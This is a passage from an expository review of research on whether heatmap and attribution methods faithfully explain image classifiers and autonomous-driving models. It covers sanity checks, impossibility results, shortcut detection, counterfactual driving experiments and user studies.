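Every filter in this sum has a positive dot product with the patch y. With enough filters, their components in other directions cancel and their components along y add up, so the sum is proportional to y. The method therefore reproduces the patch and, when repeated across the image, the whole photograph, regardless of which class the user asked about. For color filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a close copy.

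In a trained network the copy is only partial. Filters that respond to edges discard smooth patches such as sky, leaving the clean outlines that people like. Nie and colleagues used the classifier VGG-16 to compare heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. Ordinary gradient maps differed far more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did. The team also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

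A map's readability can therefore be a poor guide to its value. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller dropped gradient maps from their street-scene comparison because the maps were hard to interpret, yet gradients passed the randomization tests that the more readable guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is not the only method that is insensitive to the class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found in *CASE* that many widely used methods produce nearly identical maps for competing labels on the same image, across several convolutional networks and datasets. If the map for "pedestrian" would look the same for "cyclist", it cannot explain why the detector labelled the object "pedestrian".

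### Objections to the randomization test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result of a sanity check can depend on the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random network may both highlight it. The similarity of the two maps is then not evidence for or against the method.

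Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show. They put a digit and a geometric shape in the same picture and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. In a harder task, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The map highlighted both halves before training on this task and only the espresso afterwards. They conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer ordinary gradients.

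This is compatible with the analysis by Nie's team. Guided backpropagation shows what the convolutional layers pass on, and training on a narrow task probably changes those layers enough to alter the map. A driving detector has to recognize cars, cyclists and signs as well as pedestrians, so its layers pass on all of them, and the map may not show which of them affected a particular decision.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with the test. The first is that SSIM, the similarity score used to compare maps, depends on how brightness in one map varies with brightness in the other. Unrelated noise patterns have almost no such relationship, so a noisy method gets a good result even if its maps are meaningless. Gradient maps are noisy, which partly explains why they did so well.

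The second problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot make it affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also have changed little. The team then covered parts of images with blurred patches and compared the effect on the output with the heatmaps. Guided backpropagation performed clearly better than ordinary gradients on this test, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

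The critics accept that a useful heatmap has to depend on the network's parameters, but they dispute what one test can establish about that. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise treats a failure as a fact about one combination of method, network and task. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), later researchers have changed the procedure, for example by randomizing from the input upward. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomization tests to detectors, which are closer to a vehicle's perception model. An engineer considering a heatmap method would do best to run the tests on her own detector and road images. A failure would be a serious warning, but a pass would be weak evidence, since noise can pass too.

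### What a proof rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on an important family of methods, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP scores a feature by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other features. Both methods compare the image with a baseline, such as a black image or a set of training images, and both have two properties that people usually consider advantages:

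- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to the model's output for this image minus its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from such a score about the model's behavior near the image, for example whether the output would change if the crosswalk stripes were a little dimmer. It assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she cares about, and that the model could take a wide variety of forms, including functions made of straight segments. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. For any rule that turns the score into a verdict,

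specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case probability of flagging a model that has the suspected dependence, and specificity is its worst-case probability of not flagging a model that lacks it. If a rule flags each dependent model with a probability of at least 90%, it also flags some models without the dependence with a probability of at least 90%. A user who ignored the heatmap and flagged models at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

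A simple example shows why. Suppose the stripes have a brightness of 0.8, the baseline is a brightness of 0, and everything else in the image is fixed. With only one feature, completeness forces its score to equal the detector's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0. Three detectors all give the pedestrian 0.9 at the current brightness:

| Detector | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Attribution score | Effect of slight dimming |
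|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | None |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Output falls to 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | Output falls to 0.4 |

A and B have the same score but behave differently when the stripes fade. C behaves like B but has a different score, zero, which would suggest that the stripes don't matter. The proof shows more generally that one can give a model any score without changing its behavior near the image, by changing its behavior farther away.

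The theorem covers the worst case over all models of a given kind, but training produces only some of them. It also doesn't cover methods that lack the two properties, such as Grad-CAM and ordinary gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. They therefore ran experiments to see whether heatmaps are more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case.

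Bilodeau's team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections. To find the true answer, they varied one feature at a time and recorded the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing for almost every dataset and task. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, whereas an inspector looks at regions such as a leg or a stripe. The experiments are therefore less relevant to ordinary inspection than the theorem, which the team extends to groups of features.

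The paper's alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose that one feature can vary over a range δ, that an effect counts if it exceeds ε, and that the output can change at a rate of at most L. A test with n random variations never raises a false alarm, and its chance of finding a real dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five variations give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and Bilodeau's team estimates roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels. An engineer can avoid this by treating the stripes as one feature and fading them out as a whole. She will rarely know L for a real detector, so the guarantee is mostly theoretical, but the procedure measures what she wants to know.

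### A watermark on pictures of horses

The best-known success of heatmaps shows what they can add to such experiments. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarize small patches of an image statistically. Their average precision on horses, a common accuracy score, was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

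The team produced heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels so that the pixels' shares add up to the output. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright watermark. About one in five horse pictures had a similar mark, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection.

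The researchers then removed the watermark, and the older model no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model detected a horse. The heatmap had pointed the researchers to the watermark, and these edits established that the older model depended on it. The accuracy scores had not revealed this dependence because the test pictures carried the same watermark as the training pictures.

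Heatmaps also showed that the older model recognized boats mainly by the water below them. It classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". Its reliance on water resembles the pedestrian detector's reliance on the crosswalk.

The network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they checked its heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. To make photographs square, the software had filled the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aircraft photographs this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use. The team found the shortcut only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. Changing how the software filled the edges then strongly affected the network's output.

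### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Four years after the randomization study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the inspector doesn't already suspect. They planted three cues in training images: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared only in images of one class. The images were photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which networks had to judge the patient's age group. A network counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

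The team used SSIM to compare heatmaps. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Method | Network uses the tag: match between its map and the tag | Image has no tag: similarity of maps from the shortcut network and a normal one | Network ignores the tag: match between its map and the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
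| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad, an average over noisy copies of the image | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column shows that the maps mostly highlighted the tag, as they should, when the image contained it and the network used it. The last column shows that they also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. For dogs, the results were nearly the same in both cases. Gradient maps matched the tag at 0.71 for networks that used it and at 0.76 for those that didn't. An engineer who sees a bright patch on the crosswalk would therefore still have to test whether the detector relies on the crosswalk.

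The middle column represents an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The numbers alone support this only for guided backpropagation, since the other three methods produced rather different maps for the two networks. But she would normally have only one network, so she couldn't compare maps, and nothing in the one map would point to a missing tag. All the methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The team also tested 200 people, and those who weren't warned about possible cues did not conclusively reject the shortcut networks with any of the explanations.

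Others have disputed how general this failure is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, proposes another way to measure whether explanations can expose an unknown shortcut and argues that some may. A small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also had more favorable results. In a training set of cars and cats, every car picture had a white 5-by-5-pixel square added to its top left corner. On pictures with the square, the network was 98.0% accurate and the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map was always on the square. On pictures without it, accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 86.5% for a network that had never seen the square, but the brightest point was in that corner 92% of the time.

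So the heatmap of an image without the square can sometimes reveal the shortcut, perhaps because the network also uses the square's absence as evidence for a cat. But an inspector who didn't know about the square would see a bright patch on an empty corner and might dismiss it as noise. The drop in accuracy exposed the problem without any heatmap, although someone had to test the network on images without the square.

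The watermark discovery and the planted-shortcut failures are compatible because the conditions differed. The watermark was small, visible and always near the bottom of the picture, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse images, so the researchers were bound to come across it. They also had a second model whose map looked quite different. In the least favorable of Adebayo's tests, the image did not contain the cue, and a blurred background has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

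The chance of finding the cue depends heavily on how often it appears. If a share p of images contains it, the probability that a random sample of n heatmaps includes at least one such image is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 20% and n = 20, this is about 99%. If the cue appears in one image out of a thousand, the probability is 2% with 20 heatmaps and only 63% with 1,000. The inspector may also fail to notice a cue that is in the sample, as the blue strips around the aircraft show.

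Programs that analyze many heatmaps together could reduce this problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for examining images one at a time, without a statistical test across the dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of several models. This works better for finding a watermark in a fixed corner than for finding crosswalk stripes, which move around the image as the car drives. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and report finding small planted patches that conventional heatmaps missed. For a pedestrian detector, this might lead the engineer to a group of training images with crosswalks.

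### When methods disagree

An engineer who doubts one heatmap may try another method and get a different explanation. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to settle them, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) says practitioners still cannot do so reliably. That paper studies how models with matching predictions can also have different explanations.

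Some disagreements arise because the methods calculate different things. In the earlier example, where the pedestrian score is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the head and legs are both fully visible, gradients give each of them 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each 0.5. Covering only one of them doesn't change the score, but covering both reduces it to 0. All of these results are correct. An engineer who wants to know whether the detector would still find a person whose legs are behind a parked car should look at the result for covering the legs.

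Other disagreements may come from a faulty method. Researchers usually check for this by removing the pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls, but these removal tests also disagree with each other. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a method can do well when the researcher removes the most important pixels first and badly when she starts with the least important. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the removed regions, on what replaces them, and on whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one. The predicted and correct classes differ when a perception model misses a pedestrian.

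Someone can also deliberately alter a heatmap without changing the model's output, so a safety assessor should know who produced the map and how.

### Benchmarks with known answers

To decide which method is right, researchers need cases in which they know what the model used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that outlining the bird in a photograph doesn't give the correct heatmap for "bird", because the network may have used the background. The paper instead places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, where the background should carry no information about the shape. Some shapes are very small, to challenge methods that produce coarse maps. This matters for driving because a distant pedestrian may occupy less than one cell of a Grad-CAM grid.

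Even then, the researchers have to assume that the trained network uses the shape. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this assumption by pairing synthetic data with handmade models whose workings are known exactly. However, a handmade model may have little in common with a large trained detector. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) identifies a similar trade-off in benchmarks for tabular data, where some define the correct answer without reference to the model and others work only for particular explanation methods or settings.

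The planted object can also make a benchmark too easy. *Feature salience* (2026) finds that explanations tend to highlight whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative for the task. A method that only highlights conspicuous objects would then score well on a benchmark with conspicuous cues. The paper calls for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

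This casts some doubt on the encouraging result with the white square, and it matters for road scenes. Crosswalk stripes are bright and have sharp edges, so a heatmap might highlight them even if the detector ignores them. A woman in dark clothing at night contrasts little with her surroundings, so the heatmap might stay dark where she stands even if the detector relies on those pixels. Before trusting the method on a detector, an engineer could check for both errors by training copies of the detector with planted cues, some as bright as the stripes and some as faint as the woman.

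## Experiments on driving networks

A driving network outputs a steering angle or a path, which is more convenient for experiments than the label a network gives a photograph. Researchers can change part of the road image or part of the network and measure how far the car's course shifts. Such experiments can check whether a heatmap is faithful, and some show what the network relies on without using a heatmap.

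### Moving and masking parts of the road

NVIDIA's PilotNet takes an image of the road ahead and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The company's engineers ran VisualBackProp in a test car and displayed its masks on a monitor. The masks highlighted lane lines, the bottom edges of cars and, on a street without markings, the parked cars. These highlights are plausible, but VisualBackProp leaves out the network's last layers, so the masks could not show that these objects determined the steering.

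Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, measured how shifting different parts of an image changed the network's steering. They selected all pixels where the mask exceeded a threshold, added a 30-pixel margin, and treated the rest of the image as background. They then separately shifted the highlighted part, the background and the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in the steering output, 1/r, over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

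This is good evidence that the masks are faithful on average, but weaker evidence about single objects. With the margin, a line one pixel wide becomes a band 61 pixels wide, so a good deal of road surface moved with the markings. All the highlighted objects moved together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the lane line from that of the parked car. A median can also hide a few images in which the background controlled the steering.

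The experiment would have had the same result if PilotNet had steered by a shortcut and the mask had correctly highlighted it. People still had to judge whether roadside bushes are a good cue for steering, and Bojarski and colleagues judged that the learned features "make sense".

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether the image regions their steering network attended to affected its predictions. The network multiplies the features in each cell of a 10-by-20 grid by an attention weight, and adding these weights left its accuracy about the same. Some of its attention fell on trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. For the test, a program scattered 500 points over the attention map, most densely where attention was high, and grouped neighboring points into clusters. Taking one cluster at a time,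 it drew an outline around the cluster, set the pixels inside to zero and ran the network again. If the steering prediction got no worse, the program removed that cluster from the map. It removed 62% of the clusters on one set of recordings and 58% on another.

More than half of the bright patches therefore had no measurable effect on the steering. Someone who saw a patch on a bush and concluded that the network used bushes to steer would often have been wrong, and someone reassured by a patch on a lane marking might have been wrong too.

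The masking test also introduces errors. As with D-RISE, the blacked-out pixels may themselves disturb the network. If either lane marking alone is enough to steer by, the program deletes both from the map. The program also keeps a region only if hiding it makes the prediction less accurate. A shadow that pulls the steering the wrong way could therefore disappear from the map because hiding it improves the prediction, although a safety engineer would particularly want to know about it.

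### Erasing a pedestrian from the scene

Image generators have since made it possible to remove objects more realistically. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a collection of driving images in which a generator removes one object at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. The edited images stay close to what a camera could record, so a change in a perception model's output is more likely to be caused by the missing object.

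*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such edits to test whether six published driving models react to pedestrians. Three of the six were vision-language-action models, which combine image processing with a language model and output a planned path, often with a written reason. The team erased a pedestrian near the car's course from each of 246 street scenes in Singapore and compared the paths each model planned with and without the pedestrian. The car was stationary in most of the recordings, so the team also gave the models made-up speeds of 4 and 8 meters per second.

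In 787 of the 4,428 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a meter of where she later walked, so she should have affected the path. Her presence shifted the path by at least half a meter on average and added at least half a meter of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Among cases at the recorded speeds, the figure was 1 in 53.

For comparison, the team left the pedestrian in and darkened the image to resemble night. On a second set of street images, erasing the pedestrian moved each model's path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because darkening changes the whole image, while the pedestrian occupies a small part of it. But the planned speed rose in the dark for three of the models, by 37% for one of them, which is hard to defend as sensible.

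The edits also show why some models looked safe. The DiffusionDrive model planned to drive only half as far as the human driver had, so its paths seldom reached the pedestrian, whether or not she was in the image. Judged by collisions alone, the model would have appeared to avoid her.

An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images and still found her in 8.5% of the edited ones. That share is too small to explain the low rate of avoidance. A more serious limitation is that each plan came from a recorded moment and covered 2.5 seconds, so the car never moved closer and got another chance to brake.

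### Effects mistaken for causes

If the pedestrian has so little influence on the path, something else must determine it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a study of networks that learn by imitating an expert, suggests a likely candidate. It describes two hypothetical models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered, so it can't use the light. Model A learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well but treats an effect of braking as its cause. On the road, no human driver presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

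To test whether real networks do this, the team trained some to play video games from an expert's recordings, with the expert's previous action printed on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the networks given this number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training, but they played worse. The paper also reproduces another group's results for driving in a realistic video game. A network given the car's recent positions predicted held-back recordings better than a network without them. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

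Comparing two networks that differ only in one input can therefore expose a dependence that improves results on ordinary test data. But someone has to guess which input to withhold and then let the networks drive. De Haan and colleagues propose automating this search by training one network that works with any subset of the inputs. They then test different subsets by letting the network drive with them or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the network's decisions depend on the subset. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and a camera image isn't divided into a few separate inputs such as "brake light" and "pedestrian".

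A faithful heatmap of the camera image would reveal a model's reliance on a brake light in the image, but not on the car's speed history, which many driving models receive as a list of numbers. Such a heatmap could highlight a pedestrian and still omit the input that mostly determines whether the car brakes.

### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found such a case in Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 meters ahead. Given one scene of each kind, a simple classifier that received only the model's internal visual features would score the obstacle scene higher 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 meters ahead,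 most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

The team then removed one input at a time from 120 recorded drives. Removing the speed history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras had much more relative influence on the planned sideways motion. This would explain how a model can follow a lane well and still respond weakly to a stopped car.

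Two further experiments support the diagnosis. In the first, the model kept replanning as it drove, and a car ahead that was already in the simulation stopped. The model had to brake to avoid the car in 24 scenes, and hit it in 13 of them. In the second, the team added a penalty for paths that entered the obstacle's position, without changing the model's parameters, and the collisions in those 24 scenes fell to zero. The model could therefore plan a stop, and it had information about the obstacle, but that information had too little influence on the path.

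A decoder attached to those features might therefore draw the obstacle correctly even when the car was about to hit it. The failure may be rare in normal traffic, since only 2.5% of the paths passed through the object's position in ordinary recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead. Camera images can also affect how a model drives. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a simulated scene in which a model slowed down for a stationary car when it had camera images but drove on without them.

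In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) changed a driving network's internal state directly. They trained a small single-camera planner, and then a second network that re-expressed the planner's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. When they edited images to change a traffic light or add a stop sign, particular features responded. When they turned up single features, the planned path predictably shifted sideways, curved or slowed. To argue that the car brakes because of a stop sign, an engineer needs both the image edits, to show that the sign activates a feature, and the internal changes, to show that this feature slows the car.

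The same team varied the image, the route instruction and the past motion separately. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. These shares depend on the researchers' choice of alternatives, here three route instructions and two motion histories, so they are not a general measure of how much the planner uses its camera.

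### Comparing the evidence in real and synthetic images

Developers test perception models on many synthetic images because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. Getting the same output for a real scene and its synthetic copy doesn't prove that the simulation is a fair substitute, because the model might use the road in one image and the sky in the other. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for such differences.

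Their program starts with an image x and searches for a slightly altered image x′ that changes the network's output by a set amount. It does this by making the following quantity small:

J(x′) = (s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

Here s is a single number that summarizes the output, such as the steering value, and s_target differs from the original value of s by 0.1. The second term keeps the alteration small, and the third, called total variation, penalizes speckled images. The program keeps the version that alters the image least among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended change. The counterfactual map M(x) is the size of the alteration at each pixel, averaged over the color channels.

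To compare a real image with its synthetic copy, the program averages each map down to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates

D = (1/256) Σ_p (M_real,p − M_synthetic,p)²

If the real map has a value of 0.1 in one road cell, the synthetic map has 0.1 in one sky cell, and all other cells are zero, the distance is (0.01 + 0.01)/256, or about 0.00008. A second measure averages each map over each class of object, such as road, pole or sky, and compares the averages, so an engineer can see which objects gained or lost influence.

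The search changes pixels directly, without a generator to keep the changes realistic, so its result is closer to an adversarial example than to an alternative street scene. The map shows where small changes most easily affect the output, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole object.

The team used 96 real images from the KITTI driving dataset. A matching virtual dataset reproduces the camera's route frame by frame. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three networks processed the images: one predicted a steering value, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. This made 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases. The program ranked the cases by how similar the images and outputs were, and separately by how much the maps differed. In 426 cases (14.8%), the images and outputs ranked as similar but the maps ranked as very different.

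| Network | Such cases, out of 960 | Correlation between output agreement and map distance | Agreement with a second explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 163 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | 116 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | 147 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases, or 389 of the 2,880, would meet the rule. The actual count was 37 higher, a difference that is statistically significant but small. The observed 14.8% is not a failure rate, because the rule ranks cases against one another and would flag some in almost any collection. The correlations are more informative. They would be strongly negative if similar outputs meant similar evidence, but they are all close to zero, and positive for steering. They were even closer to zero on 60 further pairs from two other scenes. Matching outputs therefore gave almost no indication of whether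 the maps matched.

### A steering model with a planted cue

A lack of correlation could also mean that the maps are meaningless. To test this, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch added to the top left. For the first copy, the brightness of the patch encoded the correct steering value and the road was uninformative. For the second, only the road was informative. Checks confirmed that the training had worked. The first copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and barely changed when the road did.

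On 60 new images, the team set the patch to encode the original model's own prediction. Both copies then agreed equally well with the original, scoring 0.66 out of 1, so nobody could have told from this score which copy was ignoring the road. But their maps differed. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, and the map of the copy that used it placed 3.5 times the share expected by chance on the patch, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road and 0.9 times for the original model. The maps of the copy that relied on the patch were also about twice as far from the original's maps as those of the other copy.

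This is better evidence than most heatmap methods have, because the researchers knew what each copy used and the outputs did not reveal it. But only about 17% of the map (3.5 times 4.9%) lay inside the patch, although almost nothing outside it affected the model's output. The difference was clear when compared with the maps of a sound model, which a developer with a single network wouldn't have. The patch was also in a corner where the maps of a normal steering model show little weight, and the team has not yet tested a patch that overlaps the road.

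The control worked only for steering. The team tried but failed to build similar copies of the two networks that mark the drivable area and lane lines, so the remaining evidence for them is weaker. For instance, the map distance grew as the team pasted stronger cues into the image, but almost any disturbance of the image would have that effect.

Another problem is that the results can depend on the explanation method. The team recalculated the map distances with ordinary input gradients, and the table's last column gives the rank correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the cases in the same order. The correlation was 0.87 for the drivable area, but 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For the steering and lane-line networks, the choice of explanation method therefore largely determines which synthetic images look suspicious. Random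 variation in the search is a smaller concern, since repeated searches from slightly different starting points gave similar maps.

Safaei and colleagues propose an asymmetric rule. A large difference between the maps can block simulation evidence or send it to a person for review, but a small difference removes only one kind of doubt and does not show that the system is safe. They are clearly right about small differences. Acting on a large difference is reasonable for steering, where the control showed that the maps respond to a real change in what the model uses. For lane lines, a mismatch may come from the explanation method, so it seems a better reason for review than for rejection. Calculating all the maps took about 50 minutes on one chip, so a developer could realistically use them to choose which scenes to examine.

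### Written reasons for driving decisions

Some vision-language-action models write a sentence such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking" before they output a path, which looks easier to inspect than a heatmap. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo-1.5, on 1,996 driving scenarios. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images and compared the model's output with its output for the clean images. On average, the path deviated by 4.1 meters when the written reason stayed exactly the same and by 21.8 meters when the wording changed. By the paper's formula, these figures combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path, so the typical shift per point would be about 0.5 and 2.7 meters, respectively.

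A change in the stated reason is therefore a useful warning sign, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that the connection is a correlation. The disturbed image may alter the text and the path separately. The signal was also weakest under heavy noise, when the path often shifted but the text did not. The model produced equally confident statements that the lane ahead was clear for clean and badly degraded images, so a reader cannot tell from the text that the camera has become unreliable.

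In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the text by rewriting the text and leaving the images alone. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and expressed the result as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. Reversing or replacing the stated decision had an effect of 14% to 19% on Alpamayo-1.5's path. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, such changes of meaning averaged 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler averaged 16%. These two models apparently need some text, but its content matters little. Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap between text and path when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned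 distance changed by only 0.41 meters.

The text can even contradict the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes. The kind of maneuver may explain part of the difference, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model's text gave as the reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always follow the new text. A reader could correctly conclude from the new text that the model had registered the change and still be wrong about where the car was going.

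## What people notice when they inspect the pictures

Even a faithful heatmap is useful as evidence only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Researchers test this by giving people a task with a known answer and comparing those who see heatmaps with those who don't.

### Predicting a network's answer

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people with a technical background. The network labeled objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers deliberately left it imperfect. Participants predicted whether it would report a particular animal in each of 14 new photographs. The animal was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. To help them decide, they saw 12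 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap for each of the 12 examples.

Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and comes to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, rightly or wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, higher than either group's average. Participants couldn't have known this, however.

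Participants had the most difficulty predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the cases in which the network was right, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of error. Still, misses are a pedestrian detector's most dangerous errors, and the heatmaps gave little help in predicting them, because a heatmap for a missed animal usually highlights hardly anything.

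The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Features that a heatmap can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the answers from those who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% from those who hadn't. The heatmap group also mentioned background and color less often. Darkness and blur are hard to mark on a heatmap because they affect the whole image. An engineer who studies heatmaps of missed pedestrians might therefore think about heads and legs and overlook that all the images were taken at dusk.

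### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An inspector usually sees the network's output and has to decide whether it is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay people this task. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and then accepted or rejected the label. Most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images from the class the network had chosen. The network had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, altered to fool the network. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

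| Shown in addition to the label and score | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
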